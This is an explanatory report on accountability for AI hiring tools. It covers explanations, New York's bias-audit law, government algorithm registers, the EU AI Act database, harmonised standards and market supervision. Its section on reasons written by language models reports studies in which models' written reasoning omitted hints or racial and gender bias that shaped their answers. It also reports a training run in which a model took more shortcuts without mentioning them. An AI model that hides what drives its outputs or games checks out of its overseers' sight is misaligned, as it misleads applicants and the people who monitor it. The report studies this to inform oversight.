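Counterfactuals for a ranking also go out of date quickly. The certificate would have lifted her to 27th among these applicants, but next month's applicants might be stronger, and an update to the language model could change how the tool scores applicants. The council should therefore not present a counterfactual as a promise about future applications.

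### Reasons written by a language model

An organisation that scores applicants with a language model can instead ask the model to explain each score. These explanations are fluent, easy to produce and specific to the applicant, but they can give plausible reasons that had little to do with the score.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints about the answer to test questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the problem persists.

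*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* tested models on hiring decisions and found racial and gender bias that did not show in their written reasoning. An applicant who asked for the reasoning would have read about her skills and experience, and would not have learned that her race or gender might have affected the decision.

Training can make this worse by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

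The company could make a similar mistake with good intentions. If it trained the model never to cite illness or family leave as a reason, the explanations would look lawful, but the ranking might not change. A lawyer who reviewed only the explanations would be reassured whether or not the ranking had changed.

Written reasoning can still help people spot errors, such as a statement that an applicant has no payroll qualification when her CV lists one. But the council should not tell her that this reasoning explains why she ranked 140th. Rerunning the tool on an edited CV gives better evidence, because it tests the tool directly instead of relying on the model's account. A language model's scores can vary between runs, so the company should repeat the test several times before it reports a difference.

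### Simpler models or better appeals

Some researchers would avoid these problems by using models that people can understand directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a well-known argument for this in 2019. The council could use a scorecard that awards two points for each year of relevant experience and five for a payroll certificate. An applicant could then add up her own points, and that calculation would explain her score.

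Even for a simple scorecard, an explanation based on Shapley values depends on the comparison group. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the group's average. If each year of experience is worth two points, an applicant with five years would get +4 points against applicants who average three years, and −4 against a shortlist that averages seven. The weight stays the same whichever group the council picks, and the applicant can check it.

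The main drawback is that CVs are free text, so someone or something has to decide whether "ran the wages desk" counts as payroll experience. A language model could extract these facts and a scorecard could turn them into points. The model could make mistakes, but applicants could see and correct them. A simple formula may also miss unusual candidates whose value a good reader would recognise, and it can openly discriminate if the council gives points for unbroken employment. The company can test whether a scorecard would select worse candidates than the language model. If the difference is small, the scorecard seems the better choice for a public employer.

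Others reply that applicants need reasons and a fair appeal more than they need to understand a model. A recruiter cannot describe what happened in her brain when she rejected someone, and nobody asks her to, but she can give job-related reasons that someone else can check. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) takes this view and lists ways a challenge can fail even after an explanation. The person may be unable to verify the explanation, or may have evidence but nowhere to present it. A challenge needs evidence, a forum, clear standards and effective remedies as much as it needs an explanation.

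This reply is persuasive for individual cases. If a recruiter reads the payroll applicant's CV properly and shortlists her, it hardly matters whether anyone can explain the original rank. Human readings would also take little time. The council leaves about 13,000 CVs unread each year, and if 2% of those applicants asked for a reading, at three minutes each, the work would take 13 hours.

But appeals help only people who know they have something to appeal against. BEUC wants guidelines that link the explanation to the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, so that the explanation contains enough information to reveal a possible breach. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse a request. An appeal that corrects one person's ranking also leaves the tool unchanged for everyone else with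 a career gap, unless the council records the reason for the correction and passes it to the company.

Automatic explanations would be easy to produce badly, since the council could attach the same vague paragraph to every rejection. A useful one for the payroll applicant could fit on half a page:

- The council used an AI system to rank all applicants. It placed you 140th, and no recruiter read your CV.
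- The system recorded six years of payroll experience and a gap of two years.
- Without the gap, you would have ranked 22nd.
- You can ask for a recruiter to read your CV before Friday. Interviews start the following week.

Few employers would include the third line voluntarily, because it is close to an admission of discrimination. An employer that found it in a draft letter would have good reason to fix the tool before sending more letters. The deadline in the last line matters as much. If the explanation arrives after someone else has the job, the applicant may be able to use it to claim compensation, but she will be too late to get an interview.

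## Public registers and published audits

The payroll applicant can learn about her own rejection from an explanation, but not whether the tool also marks down other people with career gaps. Published records could help reveal this. In theory, organisations disclose which systems they use and how well these work, and outsiders such as journalists, researchers and unions look for problems. Customers, courts or regulators then press for changes. New York City, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have tried this, and their experience shows that it can easily fail at each stage.

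### New York City's bias audits

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion has three main duties, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises:

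- An independent auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity every year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the latest results on its website.
- It must tell candidates that it uses the tool, which characteristics the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative.

The employer does not have to grant that request unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate is disabled. The audit does not have to cover disability or age. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with it, although it may have broken other laws. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

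Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. Suppose two employers buy the same ranking tool. One gives the ranking 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each. The other gives the interview 40% and the ranking and the test 30% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, so the second employer's applicants get no protection even though the same model scores them. Outsiders also cannot see whether recruiters follow the stated weights.

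The AI Act avoids this particular problem because classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, however much weight an employer gives the score.

### What a missing audit means

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the best-known attempt to measure compliance. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They looked at the employers' websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, but did not apply for jobs. After checking what the students found and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Eleven employers had published both.

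The figures are similar for the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time. Of these, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

The lack of a published audit for 95% of employers does not prove that they broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might still be waiting for an auditor, or it might have an audit that it has hidden or put somewhere hard to find. Notices are even harder to count because employers can send them to applicants privately. The study's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance".

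The compliance rate depends on how many employers use covered tools, which nobody knows. If 80% of the 267 employers did, 14 audits would mean a compliance rate of about 7%. If only 6% did, the same 14 audits would mean a rate of 88%. Both calculations assume that every employer with an audit needed one, but one employer published its audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had avoided using them for jobs in New York. The law may therefore have changed some employers' behaviour in ways that a count of audits would miss. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent lower-paid work, where employers often receive more applications.

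### What the published audits contain

In the audits the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors in a companion study reported that many tools on the market fall below this threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has a good reason not to publish a low ratio, because it would help plaintiffs in a discrimination case. Such a case could cost much more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is about $547,500 a year.

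A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found less favourable results. It analysed 116 audits from 44 reports, all that could be found by early November 2024, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is more consistent with the earlier figure than it seems. The 13 distinct reports in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low, distributed at random, about half of such reports would have at least one low ratio.

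Some of the audits revealed very little about the tools. Employers can use "test data" when they lack enough records of real applicants, and one audit used a random number generator to invent the applicants' scores. Other audits pooled records from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit.

Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law allows auditors to leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

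*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 27 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.27/0.30 = 0.90. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 27/150 = 0.18 and the ratio 0.60. If the tool had selected all 50 instead, the ratio would be 1.71.

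These are extreme cases, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. Among the audits that reported how many people had missing data, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumption. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others. An auditor could easily publish this range beside the ratio, and doing so would discourage employers from presenting 0.90 as proof of fairness.

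Finding the audits took the team hundreds of hours because New York has no central collection. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased evidence of change over time. A public archive run by the regulator would fix both problems cheaply.

### Complaints that never arrived

New York relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the first two years of enforcement, to June 2025, and called the system "ineffective". DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026).

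The small number is weak evidence that employers were complying. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public helpline, pretending to have complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants who never received a notice would also have had little reason to call.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the independence of the companies' auditors and the data they used. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP chose the 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The review therefore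 could not identify employers that had failed to publish one. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their main numbers match DLA Piper's.

*Null Compliance* says DCWP has no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the law allows this and that DCWP rarely did it. The Comptroller seems more likely to be right, since DCWP itself blamed a lack of resources.

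DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly and to use the city's technical experts, but declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints. Although it had done little to look for violations, DCWP also maintained that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

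Enforcement may become stricter. DCWP now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Whether this leads to cases under Local Law 144 will depend largely on whether the agency starts contacting employers that have published nothing to ask which tools they use.

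### Government registers in Britain and the Netherlands

A central register of systems in use solves some of New York's problems. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government organisations to publish a record for each algorithmic tool in its scope. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes a plain-language summary tier for the public and a more detailed tier for specialists. The detailed tier includes who is responsible for the tool, how it affects decisions, what data it uses and which risks the department has assessed.

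The official *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines an algorithmic tool as one that supports or solves a specific problem "using complex algorithms". Departments therefore have to judge which algorithms are complex, much as New York employers have to judge how heavily they rely on a score.

The government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools its departments had identified by March of that year. It met the target, and the total reached 125 records. However, the target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and was based on the departments' own lists. Meeting it is evidence that departments have documented the tools they know about, but any tool a department had overlooked would be missing from both its list and the register.

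The Dutch register is larger because it also includes municipalities, provinces and other public bodies. On 5 June 2026 it had 1,450 entries, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Public bodies had classed 41 of the entries as high-risk AI systems and 653 as "impactful algorithms". The rest were in neither category.

A typical entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes what the algorithm does and gives its category, its status and any impact assessment. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to examine first, and lists a data protection impact assessment. This algorithm uses fixed rules and might not count as AI under the AI Act, so the register can reveal systems that the EU's rules would not cover.

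Coverage is very uneven. Amsterdam had 69 entries, while Maastricht and Zwolle had joined the register without publishing any. As in New York, outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation with no entries has no algorithms or has not yet described them.

Estimates of the gap vary just as widely. In December 2024, the campaign group Open State (2024) put the share of impactful government algorithms in the register at about 2%. That figure depends on an estimate of how many such algorithms exist, and the register has grown considerably since then. Better evidence comes from organisations that have counted their own. A 2025 letter to parliament from the Dutch government reported the following:

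| Organisation | Impactful algorithms identified | Entries published |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | 84 | 35 |
| Customs | 48 | 48 |

The tax authority had dealt with 39 of its 84 algorithms and grouped some into shared entries. It expected the final number to change, partly because some algorithms would never go into use. Its true coverage in 2025 was therefore closer to half than it appears in the table.

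Members of parliament have passed several motions because they were concerned that the register was filling up too slowly. In response, ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to another letter from the Dutch government. Parliament could measure progress much better if every organisation published how many of these systems it had identified and how many it had registered, as the tax authority and customs did.

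### The EU database

Article 71 of the AI Act requires the Commission to run a public, searchable database of high-risk systems. Under Article 49, providers must register most Annex III systems before sale, and public authorities must register their use. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a restricted section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

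The table gives the main contents under the Act's original 2024 text:

| Who registers | Main contents of a public entry | Left out of a restricted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Purpose, brief description of data and logic, countries of sale, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Description of data and logic, declaration of conformity, instructions for use |
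| Provider claiming the Article 6(3) exemption | Purpose, the condition it relies on and its reasons | The condition and the reasons |
| Public authority using a high-risk system | Its name, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments | Both summaries |

Article 13 gives the payroll applicant no right to see the CV tool's instructions for use, but she will be able to read them in the database, along with a summary of the council's fundamental rights assessment. If the council has acknowledged that nobody reads most of the CVs, a local newspaper could report it.

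The database may not contain the figures that New York requires. The company has to include results for particular groups in its instructions only when appropriate, and it does not have to publish an impact ratio. Because private employers do not register their use, the applicant could see that a supermarket chain's supplier sells a ranking tool, but not that the supermarket uses it. She would depend on the supermarket's own notice for that.

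The most disputed entries are for exempt systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers claiming the Article 6(3) exemption should no longer have to register. It wanted to save companies work on systems they had assessed as posing no significant risk. Parliament and the member states rejected the proposal, and the final Digital Omnibus on AI kept the duty.

New York's experience supports requiring exempt systems to register. If they did not have to, a regulator that found no entry for a hiring tool could not tell whether its provider had claimed an exemption or ignored the law. Providers can still stay out of the database by deciding that the Act's high-risk rules do not cover their product, but they have much less room for evasion than New York's employers. Registration also takes little extra work, because providers already have to write down their reasons for claiming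 an exemption.

### Security, secrecy and the readers

The case for restricting police entries is that suspects could use them. If a police force disclosed that its software flags bank transfers above a certain sum, criminals would send smaller ones. This is a good reason to keep thresholds and detailed logic secret, but a much weaker reason to hide that a force uses such software at all, because a description like "ranks reports of fraud for investigation" would help few criminals. Secrecy could do serious harm in asylum cases, because a lawyer who does not know that the authorities use dialect-detection software is less likely to challenge its mistakes.

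A better compromise would be to publish the authority's name and the general purpose of each system, with exceptions for particular investigations, and give the technical details only to the supervisor. Even for supervisors, the restricted entries contain little information and do not explain why a provider considered its system exempt. Supervisors can ask for the provider's file, but they first need a reason to think it is worth reading.

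Companies also object that publication exposes trade secrets. A short description of a tool's purpose and data reveals little that competitors could not learn from marketing material. Publishing the full instructions carries more risk, because a list of known weaknesses could help applicants manipulate the ranking. The company can, however, leave out how to exploit them.

Legal exposure explains the missing audits in New York better than secrecy does. *Null Compliance* notes that employers have no safe harbour, a promise that a published audit will not create liability. Such a promise would probably lead more employers to publish, but it could also deprive rejected applicants of their best evidence. It would be better to require auditors to send every report directly to the regulator, because employers could then no longer suppress bad results from audits they paid for.

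The remaining objection is that few ordinary people would read any of this. The Cornell students often failed to find a notice after clicking through an average of 17 pages, or an audit after 19. None of the audits they found explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a clear audit would not cover how fair the human recruiters are, so an applicant who avoided the software might face worse discrimination from them. Many of the AI statements that Australian government departments must publish are also hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

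It is therefore unrealistic to expect job applicants to police hiring software by reading about it. Specialists have made much better use of the same documents. Researchers found the invented test scores and the missing data in New York only because employers had to publish their audits, and DCWP used the researchers' lists to choose which companies to review. Public buyers such as the council could also benefit. Before it signs its contract, the council could look up how other councils have assessed the same tool and ring one to ask how often its recruiters disagree with the ranking.

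## Technical standards, conformity checks and supervision

The CV tool's entry in the EU database will include a declaration of conformity, which the company signs without any outside check. How far a buyer can trust the declaration therefore depends on which standards the company followed, how it checked its own work and whether an authority is likely to review it later.

### From a legal phrase to a check

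Article 12 requires logs that make a system traceable to a degree "appropriate" to its purpose. An engineer cannot test for "appropriate", and two inspectors could disagree about it. The draft logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, sets narrower requirements. It counts a system as traceable if someone can reconstruct enough of its operation from the logs to verify that it matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. The provider must also examine each hazardous situation it has identified. If one could cause irreversible harm, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

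With such a standard, an inspector could pick an applicant from last March and ask the company to show which version of the tool ranked her. The company would also have to decide whether losing a chance at a job is irreversible. If it is, the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is probably too short, because a pattern of discrimination can take years to emerge.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A company could therefore ignore every "should" and still claim to follow the standard. An annex matches the standard's clauses with articles of the Act, so readers can see which legal duties the standard covers.

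Companies do not have to use these standards. But once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The company can then point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. An authority may still find that the tool breaks the law, but it has to show why following the standard was not enough.

### One standard cited, the others in draft

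In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that their Technical Board adopted two decisions that autumn to help the committee that drafts the standards. The emergency measures of October 2025 allowed a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the usual final vote if the comment stage was successful.

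| Standard | Comment stage began | Publication | Cited in the Official Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 30 October 2025 | July 2026 | Yes, with effect from 14 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 7 May 2026 | Planned for 12 January 2027 | No |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 28 May 2026 | Planned for 30 May 2027 | No |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | May 2026 | Still a draft | No |

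Sources give different dates for EN 18286 because they refer to different steps. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026) and announced its publication on 30 July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*). Digital Policy Alert (2026), a policy tracker, dates the formal adoption to 12 July and records that the Commission decision citing the standard in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. The European Parliament's timeline gives October as the publication date, which fits the citation. The October date matters most to a provider, because a company that followed the standard in August had no presumption of conformity.

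EN 18286 covers only Article 17, which requires a quality management system: the company's procedures for designing, testing and documenting its products. A company could follow the standard carefully and still sell a screening tool that overlooks half of the suitable applicants. The standards for the tool itself, under Articles 9 to 15, are still missing.

The Commission could cite the logging standard shortly before the high-risk rules apply to recruitment tools on 2 December 2027. EN 18286 was cited about three months after adoption. If CEN publishes the logging standard on the planned date and the Commission again takes about three months, the citation would come around the start of September 2027, leaving companies three months to adapt.

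The planned dates are not very reliable. The logging draft reached the comment stage more than 15 months after its due date, but EN 18286 came out about six months before the date planned in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the catalogue entry for its draft.

### Why the drafting is slow

Standards bodies work by consensus. National delegations negotiate a draft in a joint committee, JTC 21, the public comments on it, and the national bodies normally vote on the result. This process is slow even for a product like a ladder, where everyone agrees on its purpose and how to test it.

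Drafters of AI standards must also address fundamental rights, which the European Commission (2025) acknowledged might appear to be a new challenge for product standards. An expert in software testing may know little about equality law. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, describe the same gap among the people who will use the standards. An engineer assessing robustness looks for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer reading Article 15 thinks about obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily tell whether the other's work is adequate.

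A lack of settled test methods makes this worse. Laboratories normally expect to repeat a test and get the same result, but a language model may rank the same CVs differently each time. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require stable measurements instead of identical outputs. For example, an inspector could accept the CV tool if its recall was 89%, 90% and 91% in three runs, even if some applicants' rankings changed. The standard or the provider would still have to specify how much variation is too much.

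Older industries have already agreed on such numbers. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe how manufacturers validate inspection methods for high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers. One widely accepted formula gives the number of tests *n* that a method must pass without missing a defect:

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

High-risk inspections typically use 95% confidence and 99% reliability, so the required sample size is *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Finding 299 defective pacemakers may be difficult, and manufacturers may have to create artificial defects, but they know the target. The company selling the CV tool could use the same formula, but it would have to choose the reliability itself and decide what counts as wrongly rejecting someone.

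A general AI standard can hardly set one threshold for every sector. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest general standards for the methods and separate profiles that set thresholds for each sector, as Tamponi and colleagues do for robustness. This is sensible, and recruitment would be a good place to start because vendors sell similar tools to many employers. Buscemi and colleagues expect much of conformity assessment to rest on expert judgement until such profiles exist. If so, an authority in one country could accept a tool that another would reject.

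The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together. It described this review in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission's checklist requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices, which is hard to reconcile with a risk management draft that lets each company set its own limit for acceptable risk. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, also gives companies considerable freedom. If a protective technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another one and justify the choice in its technical file.

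The Commission has few quick alternatives to the unfinished standards. It considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet Article 17, but rejected it because the standard's objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not show that a vendor complies with the Act. Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead. In February it had no plans to do so, but it said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

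### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

If standards settle what counts as bias, it matters who drafts them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that industry dominates the drafting committees and that defining fairness is a political decision. According to Euronews (2025), the group found that in the national bodies working on AI standards, experts representing corporate interests made up 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands.

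In its reply, the Commission cites a questionnaire with a different result, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. Both sets of figures could be right, because one covers national bodies and the other covers the European committee. The "independents" might also include consultants with corporate clients.

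Outsiders cannot settle the question because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission has no list of the experts' employers.

Counting experts also does not show how much influence each one has. A company can pay someone to attend every meeting, while EU operating grants to the trade unions' confederation average €366,000 a year for all its standards work, most of it unrelated to AI. The smaller organisations still have some power, since the one representing small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

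Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude companies that make AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to let company employees take part, but not to keep secret who they work for. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness.

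Money also limits who can read the standards, because CEN and CENELEC's members sell them. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. EN 18286 should therefore be available free on request now that the Official Journal cites it. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies commercially. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out that the court has not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

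People have the clearest right to read a standard when it is too late to change it. Anyone can comment on a draft at the public stage, but by then the committee has made most of its main choices. A disability organisation that wanted the tests to cover career gaps would need to see the text much earlier.

### Routes to the CE mark

The type of system determines who checks it before sale under Article 43.

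| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those for emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Products under Annex I that need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The notified body that assesses the product |

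A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out these assessments. It examines the provider's quality management system and technical file, and can run its own tests. When a biometric system that needs this assessment is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority assesses it instead.

The company behind the CV tool follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, and uses its technical file to assess the tool against the requirements for high-risk systems. It also checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the tool match the file. EN 18286 helps with the quality management system, but the company must still find its own way to show that the tool is accurate enough.

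The shortage of standards affects biometric providers more than recruitment companies, which can declare conformity using their own methods. A biometric provider without harmonised standards to apply has to use a notified body. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, all of these providers will need a notified body at about the same time. A shortage of notified bodies could then keep sound products off the market.

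### A self-certification of emotion recognition

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) is a rare account of an organisation assessing its own high-risk system. The system was part of an art installation that used a webcam to read visitors' faces and changed a film according to their emotions. The researchers rebuilt its model, which classifies emotions as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

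The original documentation reported accuracy, which was about 54% for the rebuilt model. Testing showed that the model's average confidence was about 27%, close to the 25% that picking one of four emotions at random would justify. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread its predictions, was 1.38, close to the maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for four options. The model was therefore almost undecided about every face, which the accuracy figure could not show.

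The researchers then improved the model with a larger network and more data, and assessed it again:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The new model passed the 60% minimum for accuracy. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so part of the gain may be due to the data. If the 78.7% covers all predictions, the new model is overconfident, because it is right only 68.2% of the time.

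The model's accuracy for people aged 70 and over was 45.6%. The researchers recorded this as a known limitation but did not fix it, because they could find no more training data for this age group and older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that the problem would have to be solved before the system was used for other purposes, but still concluded that the system met the catalogue's fairness requirements.

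Autischer and colleagues assessed only two of the catalogue's six areas, reliability and fairness, and left out others with the same level of risk for lack of time. They disclosed these limits and warned that passing did not amount to legal compliance, since the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and does not replace the procedure in the Act. Because emotion recognition is a biometric use, a company selling such a system under the high-risk rules could not currently choose self-assessment.

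### Self-assessment or an outside audit

The case study supports both sides of the argument over self-assessment. The researchers found and fixed serious faults because they could change the model and the data, while an outside auditor might only have failed the system. A provider can also test every update as soon as it is ready, without waiting for an auditor. When there is no agreed pass mark, an auditor has to rely on judgement just as a provider does.

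But the researchers also decided that their system's worst result was acceptable, even though they had no customers waiting. A company about to sign a contract with ten councils would have a much stronger reason to accept poor results for applicants with career gaps.

New York, where employers choose and pay the auditors, shows that an outside audit does not automatically solve this. An auditor who checks only procedures may also miss discrimination. Euronews quotes JTC 21 chair Sebastian Hallensleben as warning that standards bodies tend to focus on process rather than outcomes, so a CE mark does not guarantee an unbiased system.

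For recruitment tools, a limited outside test would be better than a full audit or no audit. The authority could choose the tester, and the company could pay. The tester would run a set of CVs the company had never seen through the tool, then report how many suitable applicants it missed in each main group. This test would be worth the effort because rejected applicants seldom learn enough to complain. The company could continue to assess its own logs and documents, where mistakes are easier to find later.

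### What authorities can inspect

Market surveillance authorities supervise systems once they are on sale. The Act's rules on national authorities have applied since 2 August 2025, but delays in setting up this supervision were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that market surveillance and recent incidents were on the agenda when the European AI Board, which brings the member states together, met on 17 September.

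Article 70 requires each authority to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. Few people know all of these subjects, and those who do can usually earn more elsewhere.

Even a well-staffed authority could check only a small share of systems. If it had ten inspectors, each working 44 weeks a year, and a proper review took one inspector four weeks, it could review 110 systems a year. With 2,000 high-risk systems on sale in the country, it would review each one about once every 18 years.

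The authority therefore has to choose which systems to review. New York's two complaints in two years show the danger of waiting for the public to report problems. The authority could select some systems at random. If it found serious faults in nine of 30 randomly selected systems, it could estimate that about 30% of all systems had them, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15% to 49%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to show that serious faults are widespread.

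Article 74 lets inspectors see the technical file and the data that the provider used for training and testing. They can also obtain source code if they need it to assess the system and other methods have proved insufficient. For the CV tool, the most revealing item may be the company's instructions to the language model, which could fit on a page.

If a high-risk AI system uses another firm's model and an authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, Article 75 lets the authority ask the EU's AI Office to enforce access. This makes the authority dependent on a second regulator, but otherwise 27 countries would have to pursue the same model maker separately.

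Inspectors should also run the tool themselves. The emotion recognition model looked passable on paper, and only testing revealed that its confidence was almost random.

### Monitoring after sale and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout the system's life, following a plan in the technical file. One reason is that the provider can see patterns that no single customer can.

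The council's recruiters read 1,000 randomly chosen CVs a year from below the cut-off. If the tool wrongly rejects 0.5% of these applicants, recruiters should expect to find five suitable people. If an update doubles the error rate, they should expect ten. A count of ten or more would be a reasonable warning sign, because it would happen only about 3% of the time at the old rate. But even at the new rate, the count would reach ten only about 54% of the time, so the council could easily miss the change for a year.

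If ten councils sent their counts to the company, the expected total would rise from 50 to 100, and the company would almost certainly notice the increase. The council should therefore agree in its contract to share these counts. The company should also keep each council's results separate, since pooling them can hide a local fault.

Some failures also require a report to the authority under Article 73. The time limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, or in some cases from when the deployer does:

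| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Others, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

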